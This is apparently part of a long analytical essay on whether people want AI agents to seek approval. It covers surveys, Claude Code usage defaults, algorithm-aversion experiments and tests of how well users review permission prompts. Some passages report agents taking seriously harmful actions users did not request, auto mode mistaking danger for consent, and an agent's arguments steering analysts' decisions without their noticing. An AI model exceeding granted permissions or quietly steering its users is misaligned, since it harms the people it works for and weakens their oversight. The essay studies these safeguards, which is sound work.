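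The same thing could happen with permission prompts. Suppose that out of 100 programmers, 30 clearly prefer working without prompts, 30 clearly prefer having them, and 40 don't care enough to open the settings. Then 30 people will work without prompts if prompts are on by default, and 70 will if auto-approve is the default, even though their preferences are the same in both cases.

The 30 who turned prompts off had to find the setting and go against what looked like the company's advice, so their choice is evidence of a preference. Of the 70 who keep auto-approve when it comes preset, 40 would also have kept the prompts if those had been the default, so we can't tell which they prefer. Loosening a strict default is therefore better evidence of a preference than keeping a loose one.

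Defaults can't explain why Claude Code's records up to the summer of 2026 seem to conflict with the surveys. The default then was to ask, which should have led more people to keep prompts on and brought the records closer to the surveys. If anything, more people disliked the prompts than turned them off.

The default may, however, help explain why people loosened control gradually. Anthropic suggests that auto-approve rises with experience partly because users configure the product to match their preference for more independence as they learn what Claude can do. Some may have wanted fewer prompts from the start and taken a while to change the setting, in which case their preferences changed less than their settings did.

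Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August 2026. Users can now be in auto mode without having chosen it, so those who turn prompts back on are better evidence of what people want. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps, so records from those apps will soon have the same problem. Some Claude Code users who had already chosen a different default may be asked once whether they want to switch. Their answers would be more useful than a count of who is in auto mode, because they have to choose, but people who change their default are an unusual group.

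### What the question puts in people's minds

Around eight in ten people favoured an AI seeking permission when asked directly, but only 8.8% of the open answers in Wheeler and colleagues' survey mentioned keeping control. This may be partly because the direct question introduced the idea of permission, while people answering the open question had to think of it themselves. Neither question measures how many people would be upset to find that an agent had acted without asking, though the number is probably somewhere between the two.

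The stakes also differ. The eight in ten were answering about matters like money and medicine, while many of Claude Code's permission prompts are for routine commands such as running a test. A person can want to approve decisions about money and medicine but not routine commands without contradicting themselves.

EY's survey offered the same three answers for each scenario: AI that acts by itself, AI as an assistant, or no AI. AI that acts by itself was chosen by 36% for redeeming discounts and loyalty offers, but by only 14% for financial investments. A pollster could therefore find more than twice as much enthusiasm for autonomy by asking about discounts instead of investments.

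Surveys are also subject to hypothetical bias, the tendency to answer differently when nothing depends on the answer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of the choices AI models make, notes that stated and revealed preferences diverge systematically in humans too, citing List and Gallet (2001). The direction of the bias is less clear here. A respondent doesn't have to sit through the approval prompts she asks for, which should make her ask for too many, but she also doesn't lose money when an agent pays the wrong person, which could make her ask for too few.

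Surveys about permission seem more likely to capture people's fear of a serious mistake than their annoyance at repeated requests for approval. Mentioning money or medicine brings a possible disaster to mind, but respondents have to imagine for themselves how it feels to click "yes" for the fortieth time that day. A better question would state both sides, for example by asking whether they would accept ten interruptions a week to avoid one wrong payment a year.

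### Trust or annoyance

People can also turn prompts off because they are tired of them rather than because they trust the assistant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and describes people who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic also reports that Gusto, a business customer, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

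Anthropic was promoting a feature that reduces prompts, so it had a reason to emphasise how tiresome they are. Still, its records fit the explanation fairly well. Users approve nearly every individual action but reject about two in five of the plans Claude proposes, so general trust in its judgement seems unlikely to explain the approvals. However, they could trust Claude to carry out a plan but not to make one.

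Several kinds of data could separate trust from annoyance:

- **What happened just before.** Annoyed users should turn prompts off after a burst of them, and trusting users after a run of good work.
- **What people check afterwards.** Someone who trusts the agent more should spend less time reading its finished work. Someone who was only tired of the prompts should read it as carefully as ever.
- **What they put in place of the prompts.** Claude Code users can avoid prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, or by disabling permission checks altogether. Setting up a sandbox takes effort, and a person who fully trusted the agent would have little reason to bother.

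An experiment would better show whether people turn off an agent's prompts because they are annoyed or because they trust it. Researchers could randomly vary how often the agent asks while keeping the quality of its work the same, and separately vary the quality while keeping the number of prompts the same. Turning prompts off mainly when there were more of them would point to annoyance, while doing so mainly when the agent made fewer mistakes would point to trust.

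### Studies of the same people

The most convincing way to test whether people do what they say is to ask and observe the same people. The few studies that do this cover related questions, not permission prompts.

In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four Amazon products after reading their descriptions, then again after seeing an AI summary of customer reviews and again after seeing some actual reviews, with the order varying between participants. The change in rating showed how much each source had influenced them. Participants then ranked the sources by how helpful they had been.

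Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in 27% to 28%. So people relied on AI more than they said, although their rankings matched the more influential source about two thirds of the time. The analysis was unplanned, and a summary can influence someone without being helpful. Reading a summary is also very different from letting an agent spend money. But the result makes it plausible that some people who say they monitor AI closely are mistaken.

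In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively through their choices than through written instructions, apparently because they had trouble putting them into words. Many didn't realise which method worked better for them and delegated to the less accurate agent.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people said they valued in AI responses with the responses they rewarded. Their general priorities matched the qualities they perceived in the responses but had almost no relationship, on average, with the text features chosen to represent those qualities. Specific requests were more informative, as what people asked for about length tracked how much weight they gave it. By analogy, we may learn little about which prompts a person will leave on from "I want more control over AI", but a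 good deal from "ask me before you pay anyone".

Anthropic's linked survey of Claude users comes closest to the right design, but it compares how people use Claude with what they think AI can do. Adding one question about which actions Claude should ask about before taking them would allow a direct test.

### Which evidence to use for which question

Surveys are better evidence than usage records on how many people would accept an agent and on what conditions, because usage records leave out people who don't use agents. Surveys are also better for rare, serious actions such as large payments, which few people have yet delegated often enough to leave a useful record. Survey questions that specify the action and the burden of being asked to approve it are much more useful here than questions about control in general.

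Usage records, particularly those from Claude Code before August 2026, are better evidence than surveys of how many routine prompts people will tolerate. These records apply mainly to programmers. They show that many people found the existing prompts too frequent, but not that they wanted no prompts at all.

Neither surveys nor usage records show what most people would choose if no setting came preset. A company could find out by making new users choose when they first open the agent, as the third group in the organ donation study had to. The traveller would then have to decide, before her agent had ever bought her a ticket, whether it may buy one without asking, so it would be worth asking her again after a few trips.

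## Whether people want control for its own sake or as protection against mistakes

Suppose that after a few trips, the traveller still wants to approve every booking. She may be guarding against mistakes, such as a ticket for the wrong date, or she may like making the decision herself, even when the agent would have picked the same flight.

A user who wants to approve an agent's bookings only to guard against mistakes should want this less as agents make fewer mistakes. If she values making the decision herself, she will still want to approve bookings when agents improve, and a company that drops the confirmation request once its agent's error rate is low enough will take away something she wanted to keep. She may have both reasons, and then the question is how much she would still want to approve bookings if the agent were nearly perfect.

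Claude Code users auto-approve more as they gain experience, as we would expect if people want control as protection against mistakes, but they may just be tired of the prompts. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who fear a less fulfilling life want slightly less automation, and that fear isn't about mistakes. Experiments provide more direct evidence. Most are older and use much simpler systems than today's assistants, such as a formula that predicts exam results. Because the systems were simple, the researchers knew exactly how accurate they were and could tell the participants.

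### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes causes this reluctance.

In their first experiment, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants first saw how 15 of their own predictions turned out, some saw how 15 of the model's did, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

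The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it. Their average confidence in it was 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger, did not reliably reduce people's confidence in themselves. The pattern held when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it.

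People were less willing to give up the decision after seeing mistakes, which partly supports the view that they want control as protection. If they only wanted to be in charge, the mistakes shouldn't have mattered. But people seem to have reacted more to seeing any mistakes than to who made fewer, which casts doubt on the prediction that better assistants will remove the wish for control.

Suppose an agent does ten small jobs a day and gets one in twenty wrong, so its user finds a mistake every two days. If the error rate falls to one in two hundred, she still finds one about every three weeks. That may or may not be rare enough for her to stop checking, and a laboratory session of about 20 minutes is too short to find out.

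Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster bet on the human. Fear of mistakes doesn't explain this preference well. But some of it could be a general liking for human judgement rather than a desire for control, since the human forecaster in one of the experiments was a stranger.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite of aversion. People made an estimate, saw some advice and then revised their answer. They gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The paper also reviews earlier studies, which had mixed results. People relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and when they imagined being patients, they more often followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation than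 a computer's. But on logic problems, they agreed more with an argument when they believed a computer had produced it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and it only advised them, so they still made the final decision. Someone can value an algorithm's advice and still refuse to let it decide. The traveller, for example, may trust her agent's ranking of flights more than her sister's and still want to book the flight herself.

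People are more averse to algorithms on subjective or emotional tasks, where they expect an algorithm to overlook individual circumstances (Castelo and colleagues, 2019, cited in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, 2025). *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that the same work suggests people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depends more on how effective they think it is than on how uneasy they feel about using it. This is some evidence that people want control as protection against mistakes, although unease about algorithms is not quite the same as wanting to make the decision oneself.

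Some people are still reluctant to follow algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on a visual matching task, with advice from a decision-support system. The researchers counted rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion, and the rates in the two groups were almost identical, at 45.1% and 44.4%. This measure is loose, because people who keep their first answer may just be sure of it. The researchers suggest that future studies let people actively override the system, which would be closer to what an assistant's user does.

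### What people give up to keep a decision

If people value control for its own sake, they should be willing to pay for it even when they know an algorithm would do better. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) tested this with 50 people in London.

In each round, participants chose between two shapes, one worth £10 and the other nothing. The results were random, so participants' own choices were right half the time and worth £5 on average. They could instead delegate the choice to a computer algorithm after seeing its success rate and fee.

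Suppose the algorithm is right 70% of the time and charges nothing. Delegating is then worth 0.7 × £10 = £7 on average, so a person who chooses for herself gives up £2. By varying the offer from round to round, the researchers could estimate the point of indifference, where a person was as likely to delegate as to choose. The price she puts on control, which they call the control premium, is

control premium = value of delegating at the point of indifference − value of choosing for herself

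On average, participants reached that point when delegating was worth £8.15, a premium of £3.15 over £5.00. A free algorithm would have had to be right about 82% of the time for the average participant to be as likely to use it as to guess.

Overconfidence explained part of the premium. Participants thought they were right about 57% of the time, and people who overrate their own judgement may keep a decision because they think that is safer. Adjusting for each participant's estimate of their own accuracy reduced the premium to £2.50. In rounds where participants could only lose money, the adjustment reduced it from £4.18 to £3.53.

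Participants delegated in only about 29% of rounds, when they would have done best to delegate in half. They seemed to do this knowingly, since their estimates of how well they were delegating were accurate on average. Delegating too little lowered their expected earnings by only about £0.70 a round, much less than the premium, because in many rounds the algorithm's offer was poor and they were right to refuse it.

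This is the best evidence that people value control in itself, but the researchers asked participants only how accurate they thought they were themselves, not whether they believed the algorithm's advertised success rate. Someone who reads "90%" but assumes 75% is keeping control to protect against mistakes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that delegating may feel more uncertain than choosing, which could contribute to the premium. Some participants may also have resented the fee. Choosing a shape is also quick and may be fun, so people may place less value on control over tasks such as approving a hotel invoice.

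In an experiment by Owens and colleagues (2014), people could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. To earn the most, given their beliefs about who would be right, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, which cost them between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a cleverer way to deal with doubts about the other party. They first found the point at which a participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes, so they later asked the participant to value the two gambles with no decision attached. If participants cared only about the money, they would have valued the two gambles equally. They valued the gamble from delegating more highly, which implies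 that they had needed a better gamble to make up for giving up the decision.

*On the economic value of decision rights* (Meemann) found that the value people place on making a decision themselves depends on the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether they stand to gain or lose. It was also higher among people with a stronger preference for self-determination. The evidence on losses conflicts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no significant difference between gains and losses, but *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) found that having a choice made people more satisfied with gains and made no difference to their satisfaction with losses.

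If DeCaro and colleagues are right, people may value control for its own sake mainly when the outcome is pleasant. A traveller might enjoy choosing a hotel for her holiday but be glad to let an agent rebook a cancelled flight, where every option is worse than the one she had. If she still insisted on approving the new ticket, it would probably be to guard against mistakes.

### When people can adjust the result

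*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people a little control is enough by letting them change a model's predictions. A longer draft of the paper describes four experiments. In three of them, participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks, from 1 to 100, on a maths test. They knew that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

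In the first experiment, 288 people chose between using their own predictions and the model's. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

The third experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could change the model's predictions. When they could change nothing, 47% chose to use the model. The share was 71% when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2.

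These figures are surprising if people want control as protection against mistakes. Even moving every prediction 2 percentiles in the right direction would reduce the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5 and raise the bonus by at most ten cents. A limit of 10 percentiles allows much larger corrections, so it should have been far more attractive. People also left much of their allowance unused. Those with a limit of 10 moved the predictions by 5 on average, but those with a limit of 2 moved them by only 1.3. Someone who wants to correct an error of 5 but is limited to 2 should use the full 2.

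If people value having a say for its own sake, that would explain the rise from 47% to 68%, because even a tiny adjustment makes the prediction partly theirs. But it doesn't explain why, in the same figures, more control had no greater effect than less, though people might want only a token amount.

The study's design may also explain the result. Each participant saw only one limit, so nobody could compare 2 percentiles with 10, and people may not have realized how little an adjustment of 2 would achieve. They also read that they could adjust the model's estimates "if need be", which sounds like a safeguard. Dietvorst and colleagues think that people dislike being unable to step in when they suspect an algorithm has got a particular case wrong. That is a wish for protection, which a limit of 2 percentiles would only appear to satisfy.

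The experiment suggests that people didn't calculate how many mistakes their control would prevent. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they wanted protection, because they may still have wanted control because it felt safer.

In the fourth experiment, 818 people made ten predictions under one arrangement and then chose an arrangement for ten more. Of those who could adjust the model's predictions at first, 30% chose to use the model without adjustments for the second ten, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its predictions. Having a little control early on may therefore make people more willing to give it up later. This would fit the protection view if adjusting the predictions had reassured them.

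However, participants who couldn't adjust the model only looked at its predictions, while the others entered predictions of their own. The second group may have learned how difficult the task was, a possibility Dietvorst and colleagues mention. In every group, the most popular choice for the second round was still an arrangement that let people adjust the model.

It is uncertain how far this applies to agents. Someone predicting a student's test score has no personal stake in the score, but a traveller is directly affected if an agent books her on the wrong day. Being able to change her seat would do little to make up for that mistake.

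### Robots and agents with different degrees of autonomy

Newer studies are more relevant to assistants because they vary how much a system does alone. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine using household robots with four levels of autonomy. Participants rated their sense of agency (the feeling of controlling one's surroundings) and ranked the robots for various tasks.

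Users' sense of agency depended mainly on whether the robot acted on its own and whether an outside party helped program or operate it. Users who had programmed the robot themselves largely kept their sense of agency, even though it then worked autonomously. If this is right, people can feel in control without approving each step, as long as they set the rules. For example, a traveller who has told her agent never to book a connection under an hour may feel that the resulting choice is hers.

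For riskier tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, people's preferences shifted significantly towards robots that gave the user more control. Having written the instructions evidently does not make up for the chance of a dangerous mistake. The study suggests that people want control both for its own sake and as protection against mistakes, and that which motive is stronger depends on the risk.

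In *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 American participants used a working agent. Each gave it real information about themselves, including three things they didn't want the others in a conversation to know. The agent then spoke for them in a text chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. One version asked for approval before every message, another never asked, and a third asked only when a message seemed to contain something sensitive. The researchers also varied whether the agent had all the participant's information, only the harmless part, or none.

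When the agent had all the information, and so could reveal secrets, the version that asked selectively did best on several measures. Compared with the version that always asked, it lowered privacy concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49 on seven-point scales. It also raised people's sense of control by about half a point on a five-point scale, though it gave them fewer decisions to make.

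If people wanted control for its own sake, approving every message should have felt best, but it didn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests cause fatigue, but each agent sent only about five messages, so fatigue seems unlikely to be the main reason. All the versions flagged sensitive content in the same way, so the warning alone can't explain the difference either. An agent that stops at the dangerous message may feel better to use because stopping shows that it can recognise one.

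Asking selectively lost its advantage when the agent had no personal information. In that case, the estimates imply that it raised privacy concern by about one point compared with always asking. People were most likely to feel in control (86% did) when they approved every message and the agent had no personal information to reveal. This leaves open the possibility that people want control for its own sake, since they felt in control of messages that posed little risk to them.

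Two other results make the experiment less decisive. Autonomy made no statistically significant difference to people's willingness to use the agent, but with about 50 people per group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. And 37% of participants whose agent had all their information failed to notice that it had included something they had asked to keep private, so control may protect people less than they feel it does.

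### Would reliable automation change people's minds?

None of these experiments followed people through months of using a reliable system to see whether they came to want less control. Self-driving cars would be a good place to study this, because mistakes are serious, trips are frequent, and many people enjoy driving. Safety mattered to the drivers in Zepf and colleagues' survey, which favours the view that people want control as protection against mistakes, but a single survey can't show whether a year of uneventful trips would have changed their answers.

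An experiment could separate the two motives by offering free robotaxi rides to a random half of a group of people who had never taken one, then asking the whole group several months later whether they would want to be able to take over the driving. The random split matters because people who hate giving up the wheel are unlikely to book a robotaxi, which would bias a comparison between regular passengers and everyone else. If far fewer of the passengers wanted to be able to take over, protection against mistakes would explain most of the original wish for control. The most informative answers would come from passengers who agreed that the car drove better than they did but still wanted a steering wheel.

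## Whether confirmation requests give people the control they ask for

People who want to approve an agent's actions to guard against mistakes are protected only if they notice the mistakes. Suppose the traveller's agent selects a ticket for the wrong day and asks her to confirm before paying. If she taps "yes" without reading the date, she buys the wrong ticket even though the agent asked first, as most people in the polls say they want.

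### Approval rates and missed mistakes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Anthropic thinks many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate doesn't establish this. If three commands in a hundred are bad and users reject exactly those three, they have reviewed perfectly and still approved 97% of prompts. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they do say no when they have something substantial to read, but a plan also gives them more to object to. A programmer might find a plan too ambitious or realise that she wants something else, whereas a command to run the tests is nearly always fine. To measure how well people review commands, a researcher needs to know which ones they should have rejected.

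Anthropic therefore planted dangerous commands in a coding study, for which it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

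Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode, which became Claude Code's default on several plans in August 2026, uses a second AI model to block actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

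Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Requiring every command to pass both checks would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone.

Testers also got worse at stopping dangerous commands as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

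Security researchers have long worried about the same pattern with web browser warnings, which they call habituation. After each harmless warning, people learn to expect that the next one is probably harmless too, so they give it less attention. If habituation explains the testers' decline, an agent that asks about everything makes its users worse at catching the one request that matters. The decline could also have other causes, such as tiredness. And unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point for each tester, those who had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it may have been the fastest clickers.

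### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic used this and other tests to justify the new default. The company sells the product and has something to gain from a test that human reviewers fail. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more finished code changes, and that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

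The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A programmer who might lose a month of her own work has more reason to read a command than someone paid to work in a test environment, and she is more likely to recognise the name of the folder it would delete. The experiment may therefore underestimate how many dangerous commands people catch in real projects. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

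It is less clear which way the planted command biases the result. A dangerous command unrelated to the task is unusual, because an agent's real mistakes tend to arise from the task itself. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A reviewer could easily approve that request because it looks like what the user asked for. But users who have watched an agent misunderstand them for ten minutes may be more alert than the testers were. With only one planted command per session, the test also can't show whether people become more careful after a bad experience.

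Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where people have something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant damage at least on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. Cautious people may keep manual approval for their riskiest projects, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

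Independent replies have been mixed. Willison (2026), a programmer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents that year, agrees that constant requests for approval won't keep people safe and thinks auto mode is better. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could do much harm.

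*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside evaluation from April 2026, tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. It found that auto mode missed significantly more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's own result in March was already worse than the later 89%, with auto mode letting through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than a user wanted. Anthropic said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

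The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap is very large. People would have to catch the planted commands in their own projects more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode. The evidence for a decline over a long session is weaker, though it fits the pattern of habituation.

### When asking pays

These results suggest a simple rule for when an agent should ask. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *d* the probability that the user notices if it is, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it does, the user prevents a fraction *d* of that loss but pays *c* for the interruption. Asking is therefore worthwhile if

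*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, using invented stakes, that an action has a 2% chance of being wrong, a wrong action costs $500, and each interruption costs $1 of the user's time. If a user notices 17% of mistakes, as testers did early in a session, asking saves 0.02 × 0.17 × $500 = $1.70 on average, which is 70 cents more than the interruption costs. If she notices only 5%, asking saves $0.50, which is 50 cents less than the interruption costs. Asking breaks even if she notices 10% of mistakes.

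Horvitz's reasoning about when to ask, as applied earlier to the traveller's ticket, assumed that she would answer correctly, which amounts to setting *d* at 1. With these stakes, each request to a perfect reviewer would be worth $10, so a designer who assumes perfect answers will have the agent ask far too often.

The detection rate also depends on how often the agent asks. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions a day, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. A mistake would cost $500 on ten of them and $5 on the other 90. If the agent asks about all 100 and the user's detection rate is 5%, the requests cost her $100 and save her $5.45. If it asks only about the ten with $500 at stake and her detection rate stays at 17%, the requests cost her $10 and save her $17.

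An automated check that removed 89% of the wrong actions before the user saw them would lower the chance that a remaining action is wrong from 2% to about 0.22%. Even if users caught 17% of the remaining wrong actions, asking for confirmation would then be worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $2,700.

The rule leaves out requests that lead people to reject a good action. It also treats every interruption as a burden, although some people value making decisions for their own sake. If the traveller enjoys choosing her hotel, being asked may not burden her at all, and the agent should ask even if she never catches a mistake.

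### Checking at intervals

The rule above considers one action at a time, but many tasks have steps that depend on each other. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled this problem in *When Should Users Check?*. They watched eight people deal with errors by three existing agents. The participants commonly checked the final result, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and then waited while it redid the work from that point.

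Their model calculates which checkpoints minimise the expected time this takes. It works backwards from the end of the task. For each possible next checkpoint, it adds the time needed to confirm the work so far to the expected time for what follows. If everything is right, the agent continues. If not, the user has to find and correct the first error, and the agent has to redo the steps after it. The model weights each outcome by its probability.

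In one of their examples, an agent has five steps. It gets each of the first two right 70% of the time and each of the others right 85% to 90% of the time. Someone who has just confirmed the first step should check the second and third individually, then wait until the end to check the rest. Unreliable steps get their own checks because an early error would ruin the later steps that depend on it.

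Zhou and colleagues then compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent while it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. With the intermediate checks, the tasks took about 36 seconds (13.54%) less, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to review.

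The extra checks cut the total time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early, but barely helped when it went wrong in the middle and slightly increased the time when it went wrong late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. With a more reliable agent, people would more often have checked and found nothing wrong, so they might have considered the checks less useful.

The study shows that a few well-placed checks can work better than checking only at the end, but it doesn't show that people want to approve every action. It also measures the harm from mistakes only by the time lost, so a wrong payment counts the same as a wrong menu selection that takes as long to fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

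Their model also assumes that a person who checks the work can tell whether it is right. In the earlier observations of existing agents, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. Using a realistic detection rate in the model might produce a different schedule, since checks save less time when people miss errors.

### Approving a plan

Approving a plan requires far fewer decisions than approving every command, and Claude Code users clearly take plans more seriously. But *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of 248 people using a simulated daily assistant, found that rejecting or changing a plan doesn't always improve it.

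The assistant first wrote a plan, then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. The six tasks included repaying a credit card, booking flights and setting alarms. The plans were flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three.

Editing made correct plans worse on average. In the alarm task, people who could edit the plan got the right result in 75% to 82% of cases, compared with 89% to 95% for those who had to accept it. Editing did help with a currency exchange, where the original plan combined two transactions into one step, but even then only 10% to 13% of people got the right result.

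Participants also struggled to recognise bad plans. Depending on the task and group, 79% to 97% of those who couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed ones. These plans looked plausible, which made their faults hard to spot without doing much of the work oneself.

Approving individual steps helped significantly with only one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan for that task was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, step-by-step approval raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, so more than three quarters still ended up with the wrong trip.

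These results probably understate how well plan approval works today. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and participants had to edit plans in an awkward format they had just learned. They were also planning somebody else's trip for a bonus of a few pence. Claude Code users review plans for their own projects and have a better idea of what they want. Their 39% rejection rate shows that they object to many plans, but it doesn't show that they catch most of the bad ones.

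In a more recent trial, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) had 50 professional analysts use Claude Code to study a policy's effects and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided beforehand which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

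Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most could later recall their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

This is a problem for bounded autonomy, which leaves the consequential decisions to the person. The analysts made those decisions, but the coin flips determined most of them. Since both options were defensible, following the agent wasn't a mistake, and busy experts may reasonably accept a good argument when little seems to depend on the choice. The evidence is weaker for the final recommendation, where the agent's lean raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen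 dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

The traveller may face something similar if her agent shows her three flights and recommends the 07:05. She can pick any of them, but the recommendation may largely determine which one she picks, and she may remember the choice as her own idea. The agent would influence her choice less if it asked, before recommending anything, whether she would rather arrive tonight or sleep in her own bed.

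### Pausing before irreversible steps

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang et al., 2026), by Apple researchers and a colleague, examines where people would like an agent to stop. The researchers asked 20 employees of a large technology company to use what looked like an agent that could operate websites, but a researcher in another room was controlling the mouse and keyboard. Participants either booked holiday accommodation or shopped online, and the "agent" sometimes got stuck, chose the wrong option, or reached the point of spending money or contacting someone.

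Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as making a purchase they couldn't cancel. Several wanted no interruptions before that point. One was happy for the agent to log in and add a payment method, as long as it stopped just before the final click. Participants also wanted a pause before the agent contacted another person, and one found it "a bit scary" that the agent was about to start a voice call.

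The amount of money mattered too. One participant expected people to let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked correctly a few times, but to hesitate over larger purchases. This matches the rule above, since asking is less worthwhile when the possible loss is smaller or an error is less likely. Familiarity also made a difference. Another participant wanted the agent to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, although little was at stake.

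Some of them always wanted to see a plan, to check that the agent had understood them, while others thought plans were useful only for long, risky or unfamiliar tasks. Most wouldn't watch the agent work, because it would save them little time if they had to watch it, and some pointed out that a stop button is useless to someone who isn't watching.

The study was small, and its participants all worked at one company and already knew something about such agents, so it can't show how common these wishes are. Participants only described what they wanted, so it also can't show whether they would have read the request before the final click. But they are more likely to pay attention to a single request that shows the price and date than to the fiftieth permission prompt of the day.

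The table compares four ways to keep the traveller involved in her rebooking.

| Arrangement | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent asks before every search, form and payment | The payment request looks like the thirty before it |
| Approval of a plan | She approves "find a direct flight, pay, move the hotel" | The plan is sensible, but the agent enters the wrong date |
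| Pause before irreversible steps | The agent stops once, before it pays | It doesn't realise that moving the hotel forfeits her deposit |
| Undo | The agent books, and she can cancel free for 24 hours | She doesn't notice the mistake until the next day |

Pausing before irreversible steps seems the best of the four for payments and messages, but it depends on the agent stopping at the right times. Danger may be easier to recognise than consent. In most of the cases that auto mode missed in Anthropic's March tests, it correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a set of code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The traveller's request to "sort out my trip" is just as unclear about what the agent may do with her hotel deposit.

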